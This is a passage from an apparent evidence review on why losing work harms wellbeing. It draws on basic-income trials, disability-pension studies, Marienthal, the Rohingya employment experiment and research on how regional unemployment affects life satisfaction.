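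The payments also helped recipients in different ways. In Finland they mostly replaced unemployment benefits of about the same size, so the main benefit was freedom from job-search rules and paperwork. The German recipients lived alone on modest but steady incomes, so 1,200 euros was a large addition that they did not have to share. Many of the Americans were poor, and they spent nearly all the money as it arrived. They rated their financial health higher at first, but the improvement faded, as did the improvement in their wellbeing.

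This last point may also explain why the benefit faded in the American trial but not among Swedish lottery winners. Many winners still had a good part of their prize ten years later. The American participants knew that their payments would stop, and over three years they received about $34,000 more than the comparison group. If wealth affected them as much as it did the Swedish winners, a one-off gain of that size would raise their life satisfaction by only about 0.013 SD, far too little for the trial to detect. Payments guaranteed for life might therefore do more than the American results suggest, but no trial in a rich country has tested them.

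Nor did any of these trials take work away. At most 4 or so in every 100 American participants stopped because of the money, and they were free to start again. (A trial that compared paid work with cash directly comes up in the section on why unemployment hurts.)

### What people say they would do

Almost nobody has been offered a full salary for life, so researchers have asked people to imagine it. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) and the research organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary, but 20 percent said they would stay even if they were guaranteed 120 percent of it to leave. That share was similar among people with low incomes (21 percent) and high incomes (22 percent), and slightly lower among blue-collar workers than white-collar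 workers.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what mainly attached them to their jobs. Pay and benefits came first for only 26 percent, the work itself for a third, the company of others for 23 percent, and status for 17 percent. He concludes that a basic income might not make up for what people lose besides money.

This seems right for a substantial minority, but other figures in the survey are evidence against it. Even among people who valued the work for its own sake, the typical person would leave the job for a guaranteed 80 percent of their pay. Among those who worked mainly for money, the figure was 70 percent.

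Other polls seem to show the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on a survey that asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two futures in which AI does most tasks, one where everyone had a guaranteed job and one where everyone had a guaranteed income and work was no longer central. The guaranteed job was preferred by 52 percent and the guaranteed income by 39 percent, while the other 9 percent had no preference (Perrigo 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also found that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee.

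The global survey's sample does not represent the world's population, because participants came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35. Its questions also differed from Jacobs's. He offered people money to leave their current job, while the Collective Intelligence Project described guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and better conditions. Only 26.6 percent of its respondents said their present job met their own standard for a good one, so many people could consistently want both to leave their job and to live in a world of good jobs.

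Some people who chose jobs were also considering the effects on everyone else, and expected a society without work to have more crime and drug use. Others may not have believed in the guarantee, since 56 percent did not trust their government to do what is right. Someone who thinks the payments might stop after an election has good reason to prefer a job, even if they would happily take the money from a source they trusted.

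An American study, *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc, 2025), supports this. Pelc asked employed people how willing they would be to stop working in exchange for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary. When he did not say who would pay, 69 percent leaned towards accepting and a quarter towards refusing. Average willingness on a 10-point scale was 7.07 when the cheque came from their former employer and 6.39 when it came from the government. In another of his surveys, Republicans were more reluctant than others to accept a government scheme, but no more reluctant to stop working after a lottery win. Protestants were more reluctant in both cases, which suggests an attachment to work itself.

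Pelc found that people in occupations more exposed to automation were more willing to accept the hypothetical offer, and that men and women did not consistently differ in their willingness. Yet unemployment harms men's life satisfaction more than women's. Answers to such an offer are evidently a poor guide to who suffers when a job disappears, perhaps because people can imagine the free time more easily than explaining to others why they have no job.

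Pelc also told some people that a government programme would pay their full salary and health insurance if they stopped working, and told others that it would do so if they halved their hours. Average willingness was 6.86 for stopping and 8.17 for halving. If people worked only for the wage, they should have preferred to stop entirely. Many seem to want some work, but much less than they have now.

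## How do people fare after leaving work on a disability pension?

Disability pensioners receive a regular payment for not working, similar to the offer Pelc put to employed people. Unlike most lottery winners, they have stopped working. But they had to be seriously ill to qualify, and that illness can also make them unhappy and shorten their lives, whatever effect the pension has.

People who leave work on a disability pension are in much worse health than those who don't. *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (Gelber, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports that 14 percent of Americans who joined the federal disability insurance programme between 2006 and 2010 died within four years, roughly ten times the rate for working-age adults in general. Among Finnish public employees a year away from retiring because of mental illness, 61 percent were taking antidepressants, compared with 4 percent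 of those about to retire at the normal age. *Labor market exit around retirement age in Sweden* reports that people who left work through sick leave or a disability pension bought psychiatric drugs more often than people who became unemployed, and that ordinary retirees bought them least often.

To separate the effect of the pension from that of the illness, researchers look for people whom the system treated differently for reasons unrelated to their health. The reason may be a threshold at which the payment formula changes, a date of birth, or the official who happened to handle their case.

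### Does a larger pension help?

Gelber and colleagues used the formula. In 2020, a new American disability pensioner received

monthly pension = 90% of the first $960 of average past monthly earnings + 32% of the next $4,825 + 15% of the rest

Another $100 of past monthly earnings raises the monthly pension by $90 for people who earned just under $960 a month, but by only $32 for those who earned just over it. People on the two sides of this line are otherwise much alike, so if a larger pension prevents deaths, the death rate should fall quickly as past earnings rise towards $960 and more slowly after that. Suppose it falls by 0.30 percentage points for each extra $100 below the line and by 0.09 points above it. The difference of 0.21 points corresponds to a pension difference of $58 a month, or $696 a year, so an extra $1,000 a year would lower the death rate by 0.21 ÷ 0.696 = 0.30 points.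 Economists call this method a regression kink design.

The data covered 3.6 million people who joined the programme between 1997 and 2009. At this first bend, an extra $1,000 a year led to 21 to 35 fewer deaths a year for every 10,000 pensioners, depending on the statistical method. At another bend, which affects fairly low earners with dependants, it led to 18 to 26 fewer. Gelber and colleagues found no clear effect at the highest bend, where pensions averaged about $28,900 a year. The extra money did not significantly change earnings from work at the two lower bends, so the fall in deaths there reflects higher income rather than less work.

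A likely reason is that some poor pensioners skip meals or put off seeing a doctor, and most wait up to two years for public health insurance. Among people who also qualified for a second programme that provides free health care and usually food aid, the estimated reduction at the family bend was only 0.05 points, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The benefit also came from people whom officials had approved at the first review. They were much sicker than those approved on appeal, so paying healthy people an extra $1,000 would probably prevent far fewer deaths.

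Money seems to help less with mental illness. Silver and Zhang (2022), in *Invisible Wounds*, studied more than 800,000 American veterans who claimed compensation for mental disorders. The veterans' department assigned them to medical examiners roughly at random, and some examiners consistently rated disabilities as more severe, which led to higher payments. Over five years, an extra $1,000 a year reduced the number of veterans who ever went short of food by 4.1 percent and the number who were ever homeless by 1.3 percent. Veterans also kept more medical appointments and reported slightly less pain. But the money didn't affect deaths on average, and Silver and Zhang could rule out a change of more than 0.1 percent in the rate of major depression. These veterans already had nearly free health care, which may be one reason the payments didn't lengthen their lives.

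People's decisions to claim also indicate how much the money matters to them. In *Measuring the Value of Disability Insurance from Take-Up Decisions*, Haller and Staubli (2026) compared how claims in Canada responded to a 36 percent rise in disability benefits outside Quebec in 1987 and to falls in local earnings. People deciding whether to claim weigh life on the pension against life at work, so if an extra dollar of pension leads more people to claim than a lost dollar of wages does, a dollar must be worth more to people on the pension. They estimate that it is worth 2.2 times as much. The estimate depends on a model of how people decide, and it measures the value of money, not happiness.

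### Does getting the pension help?

Being awarded a pension is a bigger change than having an existing one increased. It brings an income and health insurance, but also a strong reason not to work. *The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality* (Black, French and colleagues, 2023) used American disability insurance appeals to estimate the combined effect on mortality.

Officials reject 61 percent of applicants at the first review, and many of those rejected eventually take their case to a judge. Black, French and colleagues explain in their 2017 draft that a judge who finishes a case takes the oldest one waiting at that office, so applicants can't choose a lenient judge. If lenient judges approve 80 percent of applicants and strict judges 60 percent, the award depends on the judge for 20 applicants in every 100. Any later difference in deaths between the lenient judges' applicants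 and the strict judges' applicants must come from those 20.

For such borderline applicants, the award raised the risk of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points. Black and colleagues found that the award reduced deaths among sicker applicants, whom even a fairly strict judge would approve. There were also signs that it helped people with cancer and other conditions that are expensive to treat. In the draft, the harm appeared among people with conditions such as back trouble, which cost less to treat but can easily keep someone from working.

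Black and colleagues attribute the harm to lost work. Borderline applicants do work less after an award. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2012) compared lenient and strict examiners at the first review and found that 28 more in every 100 borderline applicants would have had a job without the pension. *Disability and Distress* (Deshpande, Gross and Su, 2019) cites studies of both examiners and judges in which awards reduced employment by around 30 percentage points.

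But if those 28 people account for all the extra deaths, their ten-year risk of death must have risen by 2.8 ÷ 0.28 = 10 percentage points, or more if the money and insurance saved some lives. That seems like a large effect from losing a job that many of them could barely manage. The estimate may be too high, or the award may also harm borderline applicants in some other way.

The two American results are compatible. Gelber and colleagues studied only the effect of payment size, among people who already had a pension and mostly could not work. Black and colleagues studied the effect of getting a pension at all, and they left out everyone approved without a hearing, the group whose lives the extra money prolonged in Gelber's study. Raising government payments to people without jobs could therefore improve their health, even if moving more people out of work would damage it.

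### What happens when the state checks again?

In 1993 the Netherlands tightened its disability pension rules and began to re-examine existing recipients. It applied the stricter criteria to those under 45 on 1 August that year. Parliament later decided that officials should judge those aged 45 to 49 by the old criteria. *Mortality Effects of Containing Moral Hazard* (García-Gómez and Gielen, 2014) compared people on either side of the age-45 cutoff, using records on 91,089 men and 46,670 women.

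The stricter criteria pushed an extra 5.6 percent of men and 6.9 percent of women off the pension. Most made up the lost money through work or other benefits, so average total income hardly changed. By 2010, the women under the stricter rules were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have died, while the men were 1.2 points less likely.

García-Gómez and Gielen suggest that the reform hurt women because it made mental disorders harder to prove, and these are more common among women on the pension than among men. The men who lost their pensions may have been healthier and benefited from working. The researchers could not test this because the records do not include diagnoses.

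The size of the effects is hard to believe. If the 5.6 percent of men who left the pension account for the whole fall in men's deaths, their risk of dying fell by about 21 percentage points. Only 15.6 percent of all the men in the study had died by 2010, so these men's risk would have to have been unusually high already. The same calculation for women gives a rise of about 20 points. The men's result also disappears when the sample includes immigrants. The study provides some evidence that strict rules can harm women with low earnings, but it's much weaker than the American evidence on payments.

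Officials re-examined people on both sides of the age line, so the Dutch comparison can't show how reassessment itself affects claimants. Barr and colleagues (2016) studied that more directly in *First, do no harm*. Between 2010 and 2013, the British government reassessed about a million disability claimants in England, faster in some areas than in others. For every 10,000 people reassessed, an area had about 6 extra suicides, 2,700 extra reports of mental health problems and 7,020 extra antidepressant prescriptions, after adjustment for deprivation and economic trends.

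These figures cover whole areas, so they do not show whether the government had reassessed the people who died. Something else may have worsened in places with many claimants during those years. Still, harm from reassessment is plausible, because a claimant who fails it can lose most of their income, and someone with severe anxiety may spend months dreading the interview.

### Is the improvement after an award relief?

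Mental health usually gets worse before people receive a disability pension and then partly recovers. *Consumption of psychotropic drugs among disability pension applicants with mental disorders* (Perhoniemi, Tuulio-Henriksson and colleagues, 2020) covers 18,087 people in Finland who applied because of a mental disorder. Successful applicants' purchases of psychiatric drugs grew by an average of 6.9 daily doses each quarter in the four years before the decision, then fell by 2.4 doses each quarter in the four years after it. At those rates, only about a third of the increase had been reversed four years after the decision.

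Purchases by rejected applicants fell just as fast, by 2.6 doses a quarter, so the fall is not good evidence that the pension brought relief. People tend to apply when they are at their worst. A woman whose depression comes and goes may apply during a bad winter and feel better by the next summer, whether or not she gets the pension.

Finnish rules may exaggerate the peak in drug use around the award of a pension. In an editorial, *Is retirement beneficial or harmful to mental health?*, Härmä (2012) notes that insurers required applicants to try medication before granting a pension, which could raise drug use even if nobody's health was getting worse. This requirement can't fully explain the peak, because Perhoniemi and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which pensioners' own reports of their symptoms also peaked around the award. Härmä also describes a study of Helsinki city employees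 whose use of antidepressants fell slightly after they retired on a disability pension, while their use of sleeping pills and sedatives rose.

The results for rejected applicants don't prove that the pension brings no relief. Some applicants may have won a pension later, and others may have bought less medicine because they couldn't afford it. Deshpande and colleagues found a similar pattern in the finances of American applicants. Bankruptcies, evictions and forced home sales peaked around the time of application and then declined for both successful and unsuccessful applicants. But using a rule that makes approval easier above a certain age, they found that an award reduced the likelihood of bankruptcy within three years by 0.81 percentage points. Much of the improvement in the Finnish data would probably have happened without the pension, and nobody yet knows how much the pension added.

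Younger people recovered least. Among successful Finnish applicants, purchases rose faster before the award in those aged 18 to 29 than in those aged 50 to 64, and fell less than half as fast afterwards.

### Do people get used to being disabled?

Some of the apparent effect of not working is the lasting effect of disability. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being*, Lucas (2007) followed people in German and British household panels from years before they became disabled to years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. In *Does happiness adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) also used British panel data but estimated that people regained about 30 to 50 percent of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. They called their calculations illustrative.

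Both studies imply that at least half the drop persists. Even Lucas's smallest estimate is larger than the average gap of 0.25 SD between unemployed and employed people. The disability alone could therefore explain why a disability pensioner is still dissatisfied five years after leaving work.

### The price of an accepted reason

Disability pensioners have a more secure income than most people without jobs. Fewer than 1 percent of American recipients leave the programme each year to return to work, and few lose their pension for other reasons before they reach retirement age or die. Disability pensioners also have an explanation for not working that most people accept. Perhoniemi and colleagues cite a study in which rejected applicants had a lower quality of life and smaller social networks than successful ones, which fits the idea that security and acceptance help. But the rejected applicants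 may already have been lonelier before they applied.

In return, people have to prove that they can't work, which often takes years. An American who appeals waits about a year for a hearing, and taking a job in the meantime weakens the case. A third of applicants still have no pension ten years after they first apply. None of these studies can isolate the effect of the medical label, because everyone who gets the label also gets the money.

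Whether someone counts as disabled also depends on which jobs exist. Haller and Staubli found that more Canadians claimed disability benefits when local earnings fell. The old Dutch rules made the connection explicit:

degree of disability = (former earnings − potential earnings) ÷ former earnings

A roofer who had earned 30,000 guilders a year, and who could still earn 24,000 at a desk after hurting his back, was rated 20 percent disabled. But officials could count only occupations that employed at least ten people in his region, and if they couldn't find five that suited him, they set his potential earnings at zero. If enough desk jobs disappeared, his rating would rise to 100 percent even though his back was no worse.

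## Why does unemployment hurt more than the lost income explains?

The oldest detailed evidence on what people lose besides a wage comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose only factory closed around 1930. About three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment payments when a group of young researchers arrived in late 1931. Marcus writes in *Austria* that Otto Bauer, the leader of the Social Democrats, had suggested studying the village to settle an argument over whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

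Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) described a village where people had far more free time and did less with it. The researchers gathered records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). Villagers borrowed fewer library books and read newspapers less carefully. Most clubs declined, but a cycling club that provided insurance gained members. After noticing that men walked down the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, the team timed them with a stopwatch from a hidden spot. One man wrote on his time sheet, "In the meantime, midday comes around".

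The researchers found resignation rather than revolt in Marienthal, which answered Bauer's question. They also sorted about a hundred families by how they were coping, and the families who coped best had the most money. "Unbroken" families had about 34 schillings a month per person, after adjustment for family size, while those in despair or apathy had 19 to 25. Everyone had lost the factory and its wages together, and the researchers had no comparison village where people had lost only one of them. The study therefore can't show how much of the harm came from being poor.

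Jahoda returned in late 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could counter the resignation. (A modern job guarantee in the same village comes up in the section on what protects people.)

### Two explanations of the harm

Decades later, Jahoda turned these observations into a theory. People take jobs for the pay, which is the manifest function of work. But a job also has effects that nobody designed it for, and she identified these latent functions by asking what the villagers had lost. A job divides the day into periods, brings people into contact with others outside the family, ties them to a purpose larger than their own, gives them status and identity, and forces them to be active.

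It matters that a job compels people to do things. The men of Marienthal were free to go to the library, but nothing made them go. Jahoda argued that people need all five functions and that few institutions apart from employment supply them together. Even a dull job may therefore do some good, and a generous payment would not be enough to replace it.

The psychologist David Fryer proposed a rival account in the 1980s. He argued that people make plans and need money and a reasonably predictable future to carry them out. Someone who doesn't know whether they can pay the rent in March will not sign up for a course in April, and may look apathetic as a result. On this view, a secure income would remove much of the harm. The income differences in Marienthal fit Fryer's account at least as well as Jahoda's.

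Unemployment seems to hurt partly through financial strain and partly through the loss of work's latent functions, such as time structure and social contact. The meta-analysis *Employment Status, Psychological Needs, and Mental Health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) found that unemployed people reported less access to these functions than employed people, and that access to them and financial strain each helped to predict mental health. But most of this evidence comes from questionnaires that ask about latent functions and mental health at the same time, and a depressed person is likely to describe their days as empty whatever caused the depression.

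### Splitting the loss into money and everything else

Economists have tried to settle the matter with a statistical split. They fit an equation to survey data:

life satisfaction = a + b × unemployed + c × log(household income) + other factors

The variable "unemployed" is 1 for people without a job and 0 for people with one. The logarithm means that a given percentage change in income has the same effect on rich and poor. The coefficient b is the loss from unemployment if income stays the same, and c determines how much the fall in income adds to that loss.

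Suppose b is −0.8 points, c is 0.5, and a layoff reduces household income by 30 percent. The income part is 0.5 × log(0.7) = −0.18 points. The total loss is therefore 0.98 points, and the lost income accounts for 18 percent of it.

In the best-known study of this kind, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) compared working-age German men's answers in a panel survey with the same men's earlier answers. They found that unemployment reduced wellbeing much more through its non-financial effects than through lost income. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) cites the study as part of a consistent body of research.

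Holding income constant can still make money look less important than it is. Studies usually control for this year's income, but people also care about savings, debts and what they will earn later. A man living on severance pay may have the same income as last year and know that he will probably never earn his old wage again. His worry about future earnings then appears in the results as a non-financial loss. People also misreport their income, and these errors make up a larger share of recorded changes in income than of recorded income levels. In comparisons over time, this pushes the estimated effect of income towards zero. Unemployed people whose household income did stay constant may also be unusual, for example because a partner started working longer hours.

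The Swedish lottery results provide a rough check that does not rely on ordinary differences in income. They implied that household income would have to rise by about 94 percent to offset an unemployment gap of 0.25 SD. If a percentage fall hurts in the same proportion, a lasting 20 percent drop in household income would change life satisfaction by

0.25 × log(0.8) ÷ log(1.94) = −0.08 SD

That is a third of the gap, but uncertainty in the lottery estimate alone means the share could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly 60 percent. A lasting 40 percent drop in income would lower wellbeing by 0.19 SD, or three-quarters of the gap, and losing income may affect wellbeing more than gaining the same amount.

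Lost income probably explains less than half of the harm from unemployment for someone with good benefits or a working partner, but it could explain most of the harm for a sole earner who never earns their old wage again.

### Unemployed people can have good days

Most people don't enjoy working, even though they lose much besides money when they lose a job. *The paradox of work* (Harford, 2026) describes a study in which nearly 1,000 employed women in Texas reconstructed a recent day. Work and the two commutes were the least pleasant parts of it. In the German diaries that Knabe and colleagues collected, employed people rated their satisfaction while working at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.6 while socialising. Only housework and job hunting scored lower than working.

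Knabe and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg in 2008. The employed rated their lives at 7.1 on average and the unemployed at 4.6. Yet their average mood over the day was almost identical, at 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed on a scale from −10 to 10. The unemployed felt worse during most activities, which lowered their average mood by 0.45 points (the saddening effect), but they also spent their time differently, which raised it by 0.46 (the time-composition effect). The unemployed slept almost an hour longer than the employed and spent about 50 more minutes a day socialising.

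The 2.5-point difference in life satisfaction is much too large to be the effect of unemployment alone. The groups also differed in education, as only 14 percent of the unemployed had a degree, compared with 55 percent of the employed. The comparison of moods is uncertain too, because interviewers approached unemployed people in job centres and only about 15 percent took part. Those who felt worst may have been the least willing to spend up to an hour talking about their day.

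Krueger and Mueller (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, found that unemployment makes people's days worse. They used weekly surveys of people receiving unemployment benefits in New Jersey, who rated their sadness during parts of the previous day from 0 to 6. The unemployed averaged 1.34, compared with 0.70 for those who had started a full-time job. When the same people went from unemployment to a full-time job, their sadness fell by 0.61 points and showed no clear trend over the next 15 weeks. The lack of a clear trend makes it less likely that the improvement was only short-lived relief, although just 271 people in the sample found such a job.

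Krueger and Mueller suggest that the German study may have missed the difference because it did not measure sadness or pain. In national American diaries, unemployed people reported more of both, but they were less tired than employed people and about equally happy and stressed. Unemployed people also rated their activities about as meaningful as employed people did (4.34 versus 4.37 out of 6). Those ratings concern particular activities, so they do not rule out a loss of purpose in life as a whole.

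In British diaries, by contrast, Hoang and Knabe found that unemployed people enjoyed their days more on average than employed people did, mainly because the employed spent so much time at work. The sample included 3,389 employed people but only 123 unemployed ones. When Hoang and Knabe re-analysed the American diaries in *Replication* (2021), they found that the results depended critically on who counts as unemployed and how researchers measure mood.

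The studies may disagree partly because they surveyed people at different times after losing their jobs. Krueger and Mueller's national comparison focused on people eligible for unemployment insurance, who had mostly lost their jobs fairly recently, while the German diaries came from the long-term unemployed. Hoang and Knabe also cite a German panel study in which becoming unemployed worsened people's emotions only in the short run. Most plausibly, a layoff makes people's days sadder for a while, and then their mood recovers more than their life satisfaction does. Still, unemployed people have more symptoms of depression and anxiety on average.

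Work also seems to matter more in people's life stories than in their diaries. According to Harford, three economists analyzed nearly 3,000 life histories that the US government collected in the late 1930s. People often mentioned friends and family, but they also repeatedly described work as a source of meaning. Many told their stories after years of mass unemployment, which may have made them value work more.

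### What changes when unemployed people retire?

When an unemployed person reaches pension age and retires, they still have no job, but other people no longer expect them to have one. Retirement should therefore not help if unemployment hurts because they have nothing to do all day, but it should help a good deal if unemployment hurts because it violates the work norm, the shared expectation that an adult of a given age and health should have a job.

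*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, used 26 rounds of the German household panel to compare 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment with 2,108 who retired from a job. When they retired, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 among the unemployed but barely changed among those who had been working, from 7.17 to 7.16. According to a press summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the gain among the unemployed was about twice that of newlyweds.

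Higher income explains little of the rise in satisfaction when unemployed people retire. Their income rose by about 6 percent, which would add only about 0.05 points at the rate estimated from lottery wins. The gain was still 0.2 to 0.3 points after Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for changes in income, health and family circumstances. The gain is also consistent with Pinquart and Schindler's study of retirement paths, in which people who had been unemployed were 2.2 times as likely as others to belong to the group whose satisfaction rose.

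It is also unlikely that people retired when they were already starting to feel better, because German rules forced many unemployed people to claim a pension as soon as they qualified. In a summary of the published article, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger when people were forced to retire.

They explain the result with an idea from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that people's wellbeing depends partly on whether they live up to what society expects of their group. A jobless 59-year-old falls short of what people expect at working age. At 61, as a pensioner, the same person meets expectations without having done anything. (The same reasoning predicts that unemployment hurts less where it is common, which the next section examines.)

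In the 2011 version, Hetschko and colleagues concluded that the work norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, because unemployed people's routines and contacts stayed the same when they retired. They later claimed only that loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent", which the evidence supports better. They assumed that daily routines stayed the same without measuring them. A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefits, so retirement removes some of the uncertainty that Fryer considered harmful.

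Retirement also ends the search for work. Unemployed people who had recently been looking for a job gained about 0.4 points more than those who had not, though this difference is just short of statistical significance. Pressure from the job centre is unlikely to explain all of it, since for most of the period unemployed people aged 58 and over could keep their benefits without accepting job offers.

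After retiring, the formerly unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than other pensioners. Most of that gap seems to have existed before they lost their jobs. Hetschko and colleagues had data on 258 of them from their last year of work, when their satisfaction averaged 6.31, about a point below that of people who went on to retire from a job. It averaged 6.25 during unemployment and 6.61 after retirement. The small fall when they became unemployed is surprising if unemployment made them unhappy. Perhaps they already feared losing their jobs in that last year of work, or perhaps retirement freed some of them from unhappy working lives as well as from unemployment.

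### Paid work compared with equal cash

The closest thing to an experiment on the effects of work apart from its wage took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh, among the hundreds of thousands of Rohingya who fled mass killings in Myanmar in 2017. Refugees there have no legal right to take ordinary jobs, but Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) obtained permission to hire some of them for their study, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*.

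Researchers recruited 745 adults under 46 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly divided the participants' 149 camp blocks into three groups. In 83 blocks, participants got a part-time job for eight weeks, working about three days a week for 150 taka a day. In another 33, they received the same 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering a five-minute weekly survey. In the remaining 33, they received only 50 taka for the survey. The 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee normally consumed.

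The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on a picture sheet what 15 neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day and did not require reading or writing.

Work raised an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. So about 70 percent of the job's benefit came from something other than the money. Depression scores fell by 0.24 SD among the workers, who also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Life satisfaction, however, rose significantly in both groups, so for people this poor, money alone was enough to improve how they judged their lives.

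After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers a surprise extra week at various wages. Roughly two-thirds were willing to work for nothing. More than half preferred unpaid work even to answering a short survey for 200 taka, about what the average refugee had in savings. These choices make it harder to dismiss the results as politeness towards the interviewers.

The experiment gives less support to some of Jahoda's latent functions than to others. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the extra conversation didn't occur on the days they worked. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their wellbeing, although every worker had some kind of schedule. There was no clear difference in how the two groups spent the rest of their time. But wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations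 with each day since a person had last worked, so the activity itself seems to have helped, and not just the label "employed".

The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families, where workers ranked themselves 0.17 SD higher than cash recipients did. This supports the idea that status matters, but it fits poorly with a simple work-norm explanation, in which unemployment hurts because it breaks the local norm. Only 11 percent of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so being out of work was normal in the camp, yet a job still helped. The refugees may have kept the expectations they grew up with in Myanmar.

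These workers did a light job for a kind employer for two months, and their lives were very different from those of most employed people. At the start, 78 percent of the refugees screened positive for depression, and many had little to do all day. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. The study also measured the benefit of getting a job, which need not equal the harm of losing one. Still, because work was assigned at random, the study is better evidence than any survey that a job can improve mental health for reasons other than pay.

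### Why men seem to suffer more

Unemployed women in Marienthal still had a household to run, which filled their day, so Jahoda and her colleagues described them as unpaid rather than truly unemployed. That would explain why the women walked faster than the men, and it fits the later finding that unemployment lowers men's life satisfaction more than women's.

Expectations about who should earn the money probably matter too. In the camps, men felt more valuable to their families when they had a job and less valuable when they received cash, while women felt more valuable in both cases. In Germany, life satisfaction rose 0.41 points more at retirement for unemployed men than for men who had a job. For women, the difference was 0.03 points.

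The German difference between men and women is 0.38 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so it could be due to chance. Women who had also been unemployed earlier in their lives gained about as much from retiring as men did. The women in the camp experiment were not typical, because they could take part only if their husbands allowed it.

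## Is losing work easier when many people lose it together?

If unemployment hurts partly because it violates the norm that people should work, it should hurt less where many people are out of work. Someone whose neighbours were also laid off has less to explain to them, and can blame the factory's closure instead of himself. But mass layoffs also leave fewer jobs to move to. Shops lose customers, house prices fall, and the town collects less tax just as more people need its help.

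There is evidence that widespread job loss can make losing work both easier and harder, but the harm is better established than the relief. Unemployment seems to hurt men somewhat less where it is common, though some researchers find no such pattern. Sudden job losses across whole regions have led to fewer marriages and more deaths.

### Does unemployment hurt less where it is common?

The best-known evidence that shared unemployment is easier to bear is *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003). It used seven rounds of a British household panel and found that unemployed people had higher wellbeing when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. The link was far stronger for men.

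Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Boon or Bane?*, looked for the same pattern in 23 rounds of the German household panel. They compared each person's life satisfaction across years as unemployment in their federal state rose and fell. The table shows the estimated change in life satisfaction, in points, when the state's unemployment rate is 10 percentage points higher.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
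| Employed | −0.17 | −0.08 (could be zero) |
| Unemployed | +0.02 (could be zero) | −0.27 |
| Unemployed, expecting to find a job easily | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Unemployed, expecting difficulty | +0.09 (could be zero) | −0.28 |

The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed men is about 1.0 points when unemployment is 10 percent and 0.8 points when it is 20 percent. Unemployed men are about as satisfied at either rate, so the gap narrows almost entirely because employed men are less satisfied. Among women, the gap widens from about 0.6 points to 0.8.

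Suppose unemployment among 100 men rises from 10 to 20 percent. By these estimates, the 80 who are still working lose 0.17 points each, or 13.6 points in total. The 10 who lose their jobs lose about 1.0 point each, or roughly 10 in total. The men still in work therefore bear more than half of the loss. Their share would be smaller if the calculation included lost wages, because the estimates hold income constant.

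Most of the effect on employed men probably comes from fear of losing their jobs. Clark and colleagues calculate that each additional percentage point of unemployment reduces the share of employed men who feel secure in their jobs by 0.75 points.

Expecting to find another job makes more difference to unemployed men's satisfaction than having many others out of work too. At 10 percent unemployment, unemployed men who expected to find work easily were about 1.2 points more satisfied than those who expected difficulty. That is about six times the 0.19 points by which the gap between employed and unemployed men narrows when unemployment is widespread. The expectations were partly accurate, since 55 percent of the pessimists were still unemployed a year later, compared with 30 percent of the optimists. Some of the 1.2 points may reflect mood, because men who feel low probably also rate their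 chances lower. Only 5 percent of the unemployed men were optimists. Still, if automation removed the prospect of another job, the loss of hope could easily outweigh any relief from shame.

### Why researchers disagree about the relief

*Regional Unemployment and Norm-Induced Effects on Life Satisfaction* (Chadi, 2011) used the same German survey, for the years 1999 to 2009, and found no relief. It estimated that unemployment lowered life satisfaction by about 0.4 points where 4 percent of workers were unemployed, and by more than 0.6 points where 20 percent were. The difference was larger when Chadi allowed for the lasting contrast between East and West Germany. When he analysed East and West separately, the relief disappeared even for men, although those samples were fairly small.

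Oesch and Lipps (2013), in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, studied Germany from 1984 to 2010 and Switzerland from 2000 to 2010. They found that losing a job hurt wellbeing as much in regions with high unemployment as in regions with low unemployment, and that repeated spells of unemployment did not hurt less.

One reason for the disagreement may be that regions are too large. Germany has 16 federal states, and a man in a Bavarian village probably does not compare himself with people across all of Bavaria. *Staying Down with the Joneses* (Howley and Knight, 2021) instead used English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents and measured distress with the General Health Questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. The gap between employed and unemployed people was 1.86 points in neighbourhoods where 4 percent of working-age adults were shut out of work, and 0.52 points where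 56 percent were. Very few neighbourhoods come close to 56 percent. An increase of 10 percentage points, which is a more ordinary difference between neighbourhoods, narrows the gap by about 0.25 points, or 14 percent.

The relief was again clear only for men. It was also stronger among people over 45, who may depend more on their neighbours for company. About half of the narrowing came from employed people feeling worse in neighbourhoods with less work, though that part of the estimate is imprecise.

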